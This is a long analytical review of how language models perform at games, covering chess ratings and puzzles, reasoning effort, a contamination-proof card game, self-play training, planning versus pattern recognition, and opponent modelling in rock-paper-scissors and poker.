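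A model may also use most of its thinking to check whether moves are legal and little to look ahead. GPT-5.5's results fit this explanation. Between no thinking and low effort, its share of legal first attempts rises from 93.1% to 98.0% and its rating rises by 420 points. If half of all retries fail, its chance of completing a 40-move game would rise from about 25% to 67%, which could account for most of the rating gain. Higher effort adds nothing more. In Terra and Luna, the last increase in effort raises the rating by hundreds of points but barely changes the legal-move rate (from 98.1% to 98.3% for Terra and from 98.4% to 98.5% for Luna), so those two models must have started choosing better moves. The explanation for GPT-5.5 remains conjecture, because ratings and legal-move rates don't show what a model was thinking about.

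Long reasoning may also make a model lose track of the position. To look ahead, the model has to write out positions that are not on the board, and an error in one carries over into the lines that follow. GPT-5.5's legal-move rate falls slightly with each increase in effort, from 98.0% at low effort to 97.6%, 97.2% and 96.8%. If its games last about 40 moves, the total drop is a little over two standard errors, and less if its illegal moves come in clusters. GPT-5.6 Sol shows no such decline, with rates between 98.7% and 99.0% at every setting, so this is at most a weakness of particular models.

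The clearest reversal comes from *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026), which introduces a two-player trading card game invented so that no model could have read about its best strategies. Each player starts with 10 life points and tries to reduce the opponent's to zero, which takes about 12 turns with three or four legal moves at each. The rules are public, but the 30 cards in the main test are kept secret outside the test. The opponent is a simple program that plays out k random games for each legal move and picks the move that won most often, so a larger k makes it stronger.

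Gemini 2.5 Flash played this program with its thinking mode on and off, in about 600 games per setting.

| Playouts per move (k) | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 29.8% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 11.0% |

All three differences are more than twice their standard errors, so thinking helped against the weakest opponent and hurt against the other two. The cause of this reversal is unknown. Alrashed and colleagues suggest that the thinking mode produces strategies that a skilled player can exploit more easily. That doesn't quite fit the opponent they used, which never adapts to the player it faces and doesn't see that player's hand. Time limits are not a good explanation either, since fewer than 0.3% of moves across all models took longer than the 60 seconds allowed.

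Some apparent limits on reasoning come from the harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's interactive puzzle games until the company changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning from previous turns and to use compaction, which condenses the running text when it grows long. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This is a developer's account of its own model, but it matters for interpreting results on reasoning effort. A harness that discards the reasoning after every move, as LLM Chess does, makes the model repeat the same analysis each turn. More effort may help more where the model can build on its earlier reasoning.

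### Several proposals at once

A tester can also use more computation by asking for several answers to the same question. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort each propose a reply, which o4-mini at medium effort then combined into one. They played at least 30 games with each arrangement against the weakest Dragon level. Three proposers did slightly better than o4-mini at medium effort alone, and five did slightly worse than three. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that adding proposers does not significantly improve results, unlike raising the effort.

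Based on o4-mini's average costs across all the games, three proposers and a combiner would cost about $2.70 a game, almost the same as one copy at high effort. With five proposers, the cost would be about $3.75. Neither estimate includes the cost of the extra text the combiner reads.

The copies probably share the same weaknesses, so if o4-mini misjudges a position at low effort, all five proposals may contain the same mistake, and the combiner has no independent way to check them. Other combinations in the study suggest that the result depends on the abilities of the models combined. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, which do not reason before answering, finished every game as proposers and combiners but never beat the random mover. When o4-mini at low effort acted as combiner, it commented on the quality of the proposals and failed to give a valid command.

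Parallel answers have helped more in mathematics. Kolasani and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for o1 on a 15-question competition. The model solved 11.1 questions on average with one attempt each, 12.5 by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 13.9 when a trained scorer chose among 1,000. The chess test used only three or five attempts, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from sampling on that scale. Such sampling would need some way to recognise the best move among the proposals, which is most of the difficulty of chess.

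### Larger models

Alrashed and colleagues ran 17 models through more than 50,000 of their card games and found a weak correlation of 0.31 between size and strategic performance. Squaring that gives about 0.10, so size would account for roughly a tenth of the differences in results. Comparisons within a model family are more informative because the developer and most of the training method stay the same. The table shows win rates in English, with "B" for billions of parameters.

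| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.0% | 14.4% | 9.6% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.0% | 30.4% | 16.4% | – |
| Qwen3 4B | – | 19.3% | 10.0% | – |
| Qwen3 8B | – | – | 8.8% | – |
| Qwen3 30B | – | 19.3% | 12.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.0% | 32.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 30.2% | 15.4% | 11.1% | 6.9% |

The largest Llama model is clearly the best of the three, but they also come from successive versions. In the Qwen3 family, the 32B model beats the 235B model at every difficulty by more than the margin of error. The body text of *Cards Against Contamination* gives somewhat different scores at k = 5 (21.5% for the 32B model and 10.1% for the 235B model), but the 32B model still leads.

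Total size may be the wrong measure for Qwen3. The 235B model uses only about 22 billion parameters per token and the 30B model about 3 billion, whereas the 32B model uses all of its parameters. By that count, the 32B model is the largest in the family, which makes its lead less surprising. This explains only the top of the ranking, because the 4B and 8B models use more parameters per token than the 30B model and do no better.

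The scoring also complicates the comparison, because the harness plays a random legal move whenever a model picks an illegal move or fails to put its move between the required markers. A more tolerant version of the harness searches the whole reply for the last legal move. This raised Qwen3 235B's win rate from about 20% to 33% at k = 2, and Qwen3 30B's from about 5% to 15% at k = 10. The strict results therefore measure formatting as well as strategy. Alrashed and colleagues describe current models as worse than random players, but if the models' own moves were worse than random ones, recovering more of them should have lowered the win rates. Even with the tolerant harness, the 235B model won only about 12% at k = 10, no better than the 30B model.

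In chess, larger size clearly helps models that do not reason first, mainly by letting them finish the game. Kolasani and colleagues tested several families against an opponent that moves at random. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0%, GPT-4.1 mini 30.4% and GPT-4.1 43.8%. Llama 3 scored 0% at 8B and 25.0% at 70B. Qwen2.5 scored 0% at 7B and 14B and 3.3% at 72B. All these points came from draws, except for one win by GPT-4.1 in 80 games. The larger models lasted longer because they made fewer invalid replies, but they were no better at winning.

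The independent list includes a similar pair, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, both at minimal effort. GPT-5 is 587 points stronger, a gap of about nine standard errors, and 91.9% of its first attempts are legal, compared with 63.7% for GPT-5 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking is 433 points above Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model, and also makes more legal moves (91.0% compared with 80.1%).

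When models reason at length, the amount of thinking can matter more than model size. At medium effort, Gemini 3 Flash has a rating 1,243 points higher than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. A game played by Flash at that setting also costs almost five times as much, even though Google charges less per token for Flash, so it must have thought for far longer. At high effort, where the costs are similar, Pro is 208 points ahead, with a standard error of 148. Comparing model sizes at the same effort setting can therefore be badly misleading unless testers count the tokens.

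### Training on games

The third cause is what a model practises during training. Alrashed and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model, for 600 steps on 10,000 examples. Of these, 2,000 came from card games played by their Monte Carlo program, with comments on the reasoning behind each move, and the rest were ordinary instruction data. The model's win rate at k = 5 rose from 16% to 30%, well above that of every other model in the table, including one nearly 80 times its size. They present this as a warning about contamination, in which a model can look strategically able because it has seen the game before.

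The experiment doesn't separate better strategy from better formatting. Two thousand worked examples would also teach a model to write its move in the required form, and each correctly written move replaces a random one. A version trained on the same ordinary data without the games would have helped isolate the games' effect. Still, a modest amount of practice on the game raised this model's score more than any increase in size did at the same difficulty.

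Researchers have also used games to teach reasoning that might carry over to other tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model by self-play, in which the model plays both sides of a game and reinforcement learning rewards the winning side. The opponent improves along with the model, and nobody has to supply correct moves. The three training games, all from TextArena, are noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. The researchers tested the model on eight exams, mostly in mathematics, and on seven games it had not trained on.

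For comparison, another model was trained to imitate 25,000 expert games played by the larger Qwen3-32B. Imitation improved results on several of the eight exams, so the games themselves contain something useful for reasoning, but self-play did better on all eight. Because both methods use game data, this is a fairly direct test of self-play against imitation, although the two also differ in how much computation they use.

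*SPIRAL* also tracks which habits of reasoning carry over from games to mathematics. Working through cases one by one was about as common in mathematics (71%) as in the games (72%), and looking for patterns was more common (45% against 35%). Calculating expected values was much less common in mathematics (28% against 78%). Weighing each outcome by its probability is central to poker but irrelevant to many mathematical problems, which would explain the drop. A habit learned in one game should likewise help most in games where the same habit is useful.

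*Stratagem* (2026) argues that ordinary self-play teaches too many tricks that work only in the training game. The model receives a reward for winning, whether it used a general method or a rule of thumb about one board. *Stratagem* therefore scales the reward by how well the reasoning would apply elsewhere, and adds a bonus for reasoning that develops as the game goes on. After training on three text games, Qwen3-4B-Base improved in mathematics, general reasoning and programming, with strong gains on competition mathematics.

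Most of these gains are on exams, so they are only indirect evidence about play in other games. They also come largely from small base models, which have had little training in answering questions. Any training that rewards complete, well-organised answers might raise such a model's exam scores, whether or not it uses games.

*GameSmith* (2026) sets up comparisons that could settle this. It replaces the three *SPIRAL* games with a large collection of computer-generated ones and trains in two stages, first on a teacher model's worked examples and then by self-play. For comparison, the same teacher produces three other training sets with the same number of tokens: examples from the *SPIRAL* games alone, reasoning examples unrelated to games, and game records with the reasoning removed. If the non-game examples worked just as well, games would have no special value as training material. If the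 records without reasoning worked just as well, the benefit would come from seeing good moves rather than the reasoning behind them. *GameSmith* repeats the main comparisons on a larger Qwen3 base model and on two models from other families that already follow instructions, which tests whether the effect depends on starting from a base model.

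## Planning ahead or recognising patterns

Training on a game can raise a model's score, but the score does not show how the model finds its moves. A player plans if it works out what could follow each of several moves, including the opponent's best replies, and picks its move by comparing the results. One way to test for planning is to change a rule so that the opponent gains a strong new reply to a move the player usually makes. A player that plans will then avoid that move, while one that relies on memory will still make it.

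A model can find a strong move without planning ahead. It may have seen the position before together with a good move, or it may follow a known rule, such as putting rooks on open files. Whether a model writes out a plan is weak evidence either way. It may describe a plan and then choose its move on other grounds, and the old completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played good chess while writing only moves.

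### A worked example: Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5. The textbook rule is to write the heaps in binary (011, 100 and 101) and leave an even number of ones in every column. Only the middle column has an odd number, so the winning move is to take 2 from the heap of 3, which turns 011 into 001.

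Now suppose players may take at most 2 objects per turn. Taking 2 from the heap of 3 is still legal, but it now loses. It leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent can then take 2 from the heap of 5, leaving 1, 4 and 3. From there the opponent has a winning answer to every move.

Taking 1 from the heap of 5 wins, because it leaves 3, 4 and 4. If the opponent takes from one heap of 4, the player takes the same number from the other. If the opponent takes 1 or 2 from the heap of 3, the player takes the rest of it. The player always has a reply and so takes the last object. A model passes this test by looking ahead, because the textbook rule gives the wrong move.

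A single correct answer proves little, though, because two of the six legal moves win (the other is to take 2 from the heap of 4), and a random player would choose one of them a third of the time. The altered game also has a known rule of its own, which is to replace each heap with its remainder after division by 3 and then apply the binary rule. A model that had read about this version could answer correctly without looking ahead. The wrong answer is more informative, since a model that takes 2 from the heap of 3 across many positions is probably applying the old rule.

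Nim was one of ten games in *GTBench* (2024), an early attempt to test strategic reasoning by having language models play one another. It separates deterministic games, such as Nim, noughts and crosses, and Connect-4, from games with chance, such as the dice game Pig and Kuhn poker. In a deterministic game with no hidden information, a player that looks far enough ahead never loses a winning position. Results from games with chance are weaker evidence about planning because luck affects them. However, all ten games had published rules and strategies, so *GTBench* could not separate planning from recall as the altered Nim position does.

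### Newly generated puzzles

To keep models from recalling the answers, Epoch AI had a program generate its 100 chess puzzles. Each simulated game starts with six random moves by each side, and then the Stockfish engine plays on at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards positions where that move captures an undefended piece or wins a more valuable piece for a less valuable one. The model receives the position as a FEN line and gets credit only if it names the best move.

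Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40% and 75%. The two best had over-the-board ratings of 2400 and 2035. Those who recorded their times took two to seven minutes per puzzle on average.

The table combines results from Epoch AI's pages on *GPT-5.2*, *Claude Opus 4.8*, *Claude Opus 4.7*, *Claude Opus 4.6* and *Claude Opus 4.5*. Some entries there give only a developer and a date. The last column gives scores on a second test, Mystery Game Puzzles.

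| Developer | Model | Released | Chess Puzzles | Mystery Game Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model of 29 September | September 2025 | 10% | 17% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 14% | 22% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21% | 25% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 41% | 28% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 52% | 36% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 51% | 34% |
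| OpenAI | Model of 7 October | October 2025 | 48% | – |
| | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 48% | 23% |
| | Another model of the same date | December 2025 | 60% | – |
| | Model of 5 March | March 2026 | 59% | – |
| | Model of 23 April | April 2026 | 62% | – |
| Any | Best score, late November 2026 | – | 83% | 95% |

When Epoch AI published the chess test in December 2025, the best score was below 40%. It has since risen to 83%, but this somewhat overstates the gain, because OpenAI's October 2025 model scores 48% on the current version of the test. Either Epoch AI had not yet run that model in December, or the new harness raised its score.

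Anthropic's models improved with every release, but only the 20-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, about three standard errors, is clearly larger than chance. Excluding GPT-5.2, OpenAI's scores barely changed from December 2025 to April 2026. The best model's score of 83% is higher than those of the strongest human players, but each player attempted only 20 puzzles, so their scores have a standard error of about 10 points. Those puzzles were also harder than the full set, and the average model scored 5.4 points lower on them. The best model therefore plausibly outperforms strong amateurs, but this is not established.

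OpenAI's model of 23 April 2026 must be GPT-5.5 or a close relative, and it solved more puzzles than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is further evidence that GPT-5.5's low rating on the independent chess list is due to something in the list's set-up rather than an inability to find good moves.

A model cannot recall the answers to new puzzles, but it could still solve many of them by recognising a familiar tactic, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Epoch AI has also published the puzzle generator, so a developer could train a model on any number of similar puzzles. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) addresses this problem by keeping the game secret. It uses 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI chose these positions in the same way as the chess positions and has not published the prompts or example positions.

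Comparing the two tests suggests that some of the chess gains were specific to chess. GPT-5.2 was 34 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on chess but only 1 point ahead on the mystery game. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's chess score rose by 38 points and its mystery-game score by 14. If better general planning had caused the whole chess gain, the mystery-game score should have risen more, unless the mystery puzzles are much harder to improve on.

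Recent models do not seem to rely only on familiarity with particular games. By late November 2026, the best mystery-game score was 95%, higher than the best chess score, so at least one recent model can find the best move in an unfamiliar variant nearly every time. Developers could not easily have trained a model for a game they could not identify, although the variant may share tactics with the well-known original.

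### From piece movement to judging a position

A puzzle score depends on several abilities, such as reading the board, knowing how pieces move and calculating the result of a sequence. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests these abilities separately with 3,500 questions.

| Category | What the model has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Find the pieces and legal moves, or give the position after up to 15 single moves | 1,100 |
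| Motifs | Spot patterns such as pins, forks and discovered checks | 600 |
| Short tactics | Find the first move of a puzzle whose solution is under six single moves long | 900 |
| Position judgment | Choose Stockfish's evaluation from five options | 500 |
| Semantic | Choose the one accurate comment on a move from four | 400 |

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, some of them both with and without thinking. GPT-5 with thinking scored highest, at 79.3% overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43% and Llama 4 Maverick 17%. Turning on thinking raised GPT-5's score by 35 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 10.

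Short tactics was the hardest category, with an average score of 17.4%. GPT-5 scored 97% on the structural questions but only 40% on position judgment, where guessing would give 20%. Wen and colleagues take the low scores on short tactics and position judgment as a sign that models are poor at search and long-term planning.

The tactics results support that conclusion better than the position judgments do. To tell a 200-centipawn advantage from a 400-centipawn one, a model has to know how Stockfish scores positions as well as what is likely to happen next. A player could plan well and still choose the wrong number. However, the tactics puzzles come from a public database on Lichess, so some models may have seen them.

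With thinking on, GPT-5 could usually keep track of the pieces through a series of moves, an ability that planning requires. Three of the eleven structural tasks ask for the exact position after a series of moves. Even if all of GPT-5's structural errors fell in those three tasks, it would still have answered about 89% of their questions correctly.

In some wrong answers, GPT-5 invented a piece or put a knight on the wrong square, and scores rose significantly when the prompt listed each piece and its square. In others, its analysis was sound but it submitted a different, worse move, so a written plan should not be treated as proof that the plan determined the move.

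### ChessArena and later models

In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models reason strategically or mainly recognise patterns. They tested 13 models in more than 800 chess games under four modes of play, and separately tested basic understanding, move selection and puzzle solving. No model beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players, and some lost to a player that chose moves at random.

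Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on chess. Its play improved substantially and came close to that of much larger reasoning models. This result fits either explanation, because the training may have taught the model to recognise useful patterns, to calculate more accurately or to make fewer illegal moves.

*ChessArena* appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but newer models have made its main result out of date. In November 2026, the independent chess list *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* ranked Maia-1900 17th, with a fixed rating of 1816. Maia-1900 imitates much stronger players than Maia-1100 does. Gemini 3 Pro at high effort, Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and GPT-6 Astra at medium effort all ranked above it, though the leads of the last two are well within their margins of error. The set-ups differ, but the best models are no longer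 limited to the level of a weak amateur.

Losing to Maia-1100 is not good evidence about planning. Maia imitates human moves, so a language model that loses to it may simply have learned fewer chess patterns.

### Unfamiliar positions and altered rules

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, vary how familiar a position is while keeping the rules the same. They use three sets of 500 positions. The first contains well-known positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second contains positions reached by playing ten random legal moves for each side, none of which is in the database. For the third, a program puts both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares, producing positions that would hardly ever arise in a game.

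The table gives the average number of centipawns lost per move compared with the best move, as measured by Stockfish, so lower is better. The loss for a single move is capped at 1,000, and an illegal move counts as 1,000. Most of the GPT figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Pleiss and colleagues report.

| Player | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
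| GPT-3.5 | 584 | 852 | 987 |
| GPT-4o | 171 | 552 | 898 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Leela Chess Zero (engine) | 4 | 18 | 54 |

Every model got worse as the positions became less familiar, and illegal moves became more common. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of well-known positions, 8.2% of those after random moves and 51.6% of the random placements. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, though nearly half of its rejected answers contained no move in a usable notation. Even when Pleiss and colleagues left out illegal moves, the GPT models with little or no reasoning did no better than random choice in the random placements.

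*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) evaluates a model on full games of two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, while in Horde, Black faces a mass of pawns and has a different objective. The tests measure separately whether the model keeps making legal moves and whether it adapts its strategy. The paper's finding, compositionality, means combining familiar parts in new ways. The model learned only chess, so the study is better evidence of what this type of network can learn than of what a general language model has learned.

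Shuffling the pieces makes memorised openings useless but leaves most tactics intact. Changing the objective, as in Horde or the altered Nim game, is a stricter test of planning because it can turn a good habit into a mistake. Renaming the pieces would change neither the moves nor the objective, so a model that translated the names back could still use everything it remembered. Pleiss and colleagues did not test whether their results depend on how the position is written.

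### The argument that gains are pattern recognition

Pleiss and colleagues make the most developed case that better chess play comes mainly from remembered patterns. They claim that models play worse in unfamiliar positions because they lack relevant training examples, that newer releases improve mostly where such examples are plentiful, and that longer reasoning mostly helps a model use what it has already learned. They conclude that neither new releases nor longer reasoning reliably extends a model's ability beyond its training data.

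The decline in unfamiliar positions is well supported, since it appears in every model tested. Familiarity also seems to affect openings in ordinary games. In *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play two games at high effort, and the first ten moves were the same in both. Recall would explain this, but so would calculating the same way each time the same position occurs.

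How much play declines in unfamiliar positions depends heavily on whether the model reasons before moving. With moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5 lost 72 centipawns per move in positions absent from the master games, less than half of what GPT-4o lost in famous openings. Before reasoning models existed, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had kept some of its skill in the strange positions that arose when Acher's games began with ten random moves.

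It is harder to show that unfamiliarity rather than difficulty causes the decline. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero learned by playing itself and looks ahead, yet its average loss was about 14 times as high in the random placements as in the well-known positions. The ratio for GPT-5 at minimal effort was 16. The engine's losses were far smaller, but the similar ratio suggests that random placements are harder to play, or at least that mistakes in them do more damage.

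Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely more on illegal moves as evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a player that has fully learned them should apply them equally well anywhere. This is their best argument, but the rules can be harder to apply on some boards than on others. Randomly scattered pieces create many more pins and checks than an opening does, and the player to move may already be in check, which makes most moves illegal. A fairer comparison would match the positions by material and number of legal moves, as Pleiss and colleagues propose for future work.

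The evidence that progress has been greater in familiar positions comes from OpenAI's models. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, the average loss fell by 91% in well-known positions, 42% after random moves and 14% in random placements. But this comparison largely excludes reasoning, which was OpenAI's main advance in that period. At moderate effort, GPT-5's loss in random placements was 70% lower than GPT-3.5's. The claim that progress is slowing is even weaker, because three models allow only two comparisons between successive models.

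Later results on unfamiliar games also count against this part of the argument. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, came out in 2026, the leading models scored below 1%, according to Pleiss and colleagues. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state, which is much closer to building a model of a new game than to recalling an old one. The puzzles have no opponent, so they test planning under fixed rules but not against another player's best replies.

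Alrashed and colleagues invented a card game played against an opponent. The models they tested played it poorly, partly because they formatted some moves incorrectly. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, so it supports the pattern-recognition argument more for the models it tested than for the newest ones.

The claim about thinking rests on a measure that almost guarantees low scores for unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues divide the percentage reduction in loss by the number of tokens GPT-5 used. Each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% in well-known positions, 7.2% after random moves and 3.8% in random placements. But GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens per well-known position and 17,000 per random placement. Since the loss can't fall by more than 100%, even perfect play in the random placements would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.

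Without that division, thinking helped most in the positions after random moves, where it cut the loss by 85%, compared with 77% in well-known positions and 65% in random placements. It also sharply reduced illegal moves. At minimal effort, GPT-5 made them in at least 70% of random placements. At moderate effort the rate was at most 30%, because each illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000 and the average loss was 299. Thinking helped least in random placements, as it would if it only helped the model retrieve familiar positions, but a 65% reduction is hard to explain that way when there were none to retrieve. Pleiss and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 only at their lowest settings, so their results don't show how these newer models play with longer thinking.

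Even if all these claims were true, the conclusion would follow only if a player could not both recognise patterns and plan, and Leela Chess Zero does both. Its network identifies promising moves and evaluates the resulting positions, and its search works out what follows from them. Better pattern recognition makes such a search more effective because it spends less time on bad moves. A language model could improve in the same way, using remembered patterns to find moves to consider and written reasoning to check them. To find out how much each part contributes, researchers would need to examine the reasoning and test whether changing a step in the calculation changes the move.

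## Modelling an opponent

A player that looks ahead has to assume something about how the opponent will reply, and chess engines generally assume the best reply. Opponent modelling means forming beliefs about a particular opponent from its behaviour and using them to choose better moves. For example, a poker player who notices that an opponent folds to almost every large bet can bluff that opponent more often than they would bluff a stranger.

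A model can play some games very well without learning anything about its opponent by following a Nash equilibrium strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player that follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average, as Fortune (2019) explains in an article on poker programs.

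### Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player

Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win scores 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

| Strategy | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time (equilibrium) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Always rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
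| Always scissors | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Equilibrium play has an expected score of 0 against every opponent, including this one. A player must average above 0 to show that it has exploited the opponent's habit, and the tester still has to rule out luck. For a player that always chooses paper, the standard deviation of one round's result is about 0.83, so the expected gain reaches two standard errors after about 44 rounds.

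A model that always plays paper would also earn 0.25 a round. To rule this out, a tester can change the opponent's most frequent move partway through. If the opponent starts to play scissors most often instead of rock, a model that keeps playing paper will lose 0.25 a round, while one that adapts to its opponent will switch to rock.

A language model that wins at poker has not necessarily modelled its opponent, because equilibrium play also profits from an opponent's mistakes. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker program that approximates equilibrium play and does not adjust to its opponents. The program still beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, by a wide margin over 150,000 hands. To show that it had modelled its opponent, a language model would have to win more than an equilibrium player would against the same opponent.

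A model would show opponent modelling in persuasion if it chose different arguments for different players and did better than with one argument for all. Winning a vote is not enough to show this, because the same speech may have worked on anyone.

### Opponents with set habits

Several research groups have used rock-paper-scissors to test adaptation directly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), each player plays 40 rounds against each of three computer opponents and knows that the opponent will change. The opponents reason at level 0, 1 or 2. In the usual scheme, a level-0 player ignores its opponent's reasoning, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 player. For example, if a level-1 opponent predicts that the player will repeat rock, it will choose paper, so the player should choose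 scissors.

A reply that beats one of these opponents can lose to the next, so a player needs to work out each opponent's level to do well against all of them. Forty rounds are enough to detect a player that does this reliably. A player choosing at random would have an average score between about −0.26 and +0.26 in 95% of 40-round blocks, whereas one that had worked out an opponent's exact rule could win nearly every round.

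*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) has six language models play rock-paper-scissors against one another and themselves, with 50 rounds per pairing. The payoffs are set so that the equilibrium is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. A model that has worked out the equilibrium will therefore play differently from one that follows the familiar advice to choose evenly. The researchers also record whether each choice repeats the previous one, beats it or loses to it, since these sequences can reveal habits such as staying with a winning move. But when two language models play each other, a high score can mean either that one predicted its opponent well or that the other was unusually predictable. Testing models against an opponent with programmed habits avoids this problem.

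*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) tested an agent that combined a language model with a separate component that proposes explanations of the opponent's behaviour. Its opponents followed patterns of varying complexity. The agent adapted to the simple patterns but not the complex ones, much as people had in an earlier experiment. Language models without the component did not reproduce these results.

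When the agent was then given an accurate description of its opponent's strategy, its score was close to the best possible against every opponent except the most complex one. It also did well when it could pick the true strategy out of a longer list. The agent could therefore use a correct belief well, but it often failed to think of the right explanation itself.

Proposing more explanations of the same kind did not help the agent, which improved only when the researchers led it to consider kinds of strategy it had not been proposing. This finding resembles the chess result in which extra proposals from copies of o4-mini added little, and it suggests that longer thinking will help with opponent modelling only if it produces new ideas about the opponent.

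### Poker against an equilibrium player

Provost and colleagues at GTO Wizard, a company that teaches poker strategy, tested more model releases than the rock-paper-scissors studies did. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against the company's program. In this game, each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones.

Results are in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. A method called AIVAT adjusts each result for luck in the cards and randomness in the program's own choices. The table gives the adjusted results, with the standard error of each change in brackets.

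| Developer | Model | Result | Standard deviation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | |
| | GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | +75.3 (15.1) |
| | GPT-5.3, extra high effort | −16.0 | 3.0 | +44.9 (8.2) |
| | GPT-5.4, extra high effort | −17.8 | 3.7 | −1.8 (4.8) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | +9.1 (6.2) |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −0.8 (4.5) |
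| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +1.9 (6.8) |

OpenAI's models clearly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3. The test included no OpenAI models between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, so it doesn't show whether the gain came steadily or in one jump. None of the changes between Google's or Anthropic's releases reaches twice its standard error.

A player that folds every hand loses 64.6 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost much more than this, and GPT-4o lost about the same. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 without reasoning, which is not clearly better than folding. At extra high effort it lost 17.8, so reasoning cut its losses by about 40 big blinds, or roughly five standard errors. Reasoning did not help every model as much, since Grok 4 lost 60.0 at high effort after more than 300 hours of play.

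Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. GPT-4 made cruder mistakes, such as describing a board with three fives as five of a kind, which is impossible with a normal deck. Such errors can cost a model money against any opponent, so correcting them would raise its score even if it modelled its opponents no better.

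Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of strategic mistake. The first is an action that loses money even against a perfect opponent, meaning one who plays the equilibrium strategy. Calling a large bet with a hopeless hand is an example. The second is a sound action taken too often or too rarely. Only the second kind exists in rock-paper-scissors, because every move earns 0 on average against a perfect opponent. A player who always chose rock would therefore break even against that opponent, but would lose every round to someone who noticed the pattern and played paper.

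GPT-5.3 makes the second kind of mistake in poker. When the opponent opens with a bet, it re-raises with only its very best cards, so its re-raises reveal that it has a strong hand. An observant opponent could fold whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised, but GTO Wizard's program does not adapt, so it does not exploit the pattern. The scores in the table therefore leave out much of what a player would lose to a good opponent modeller.

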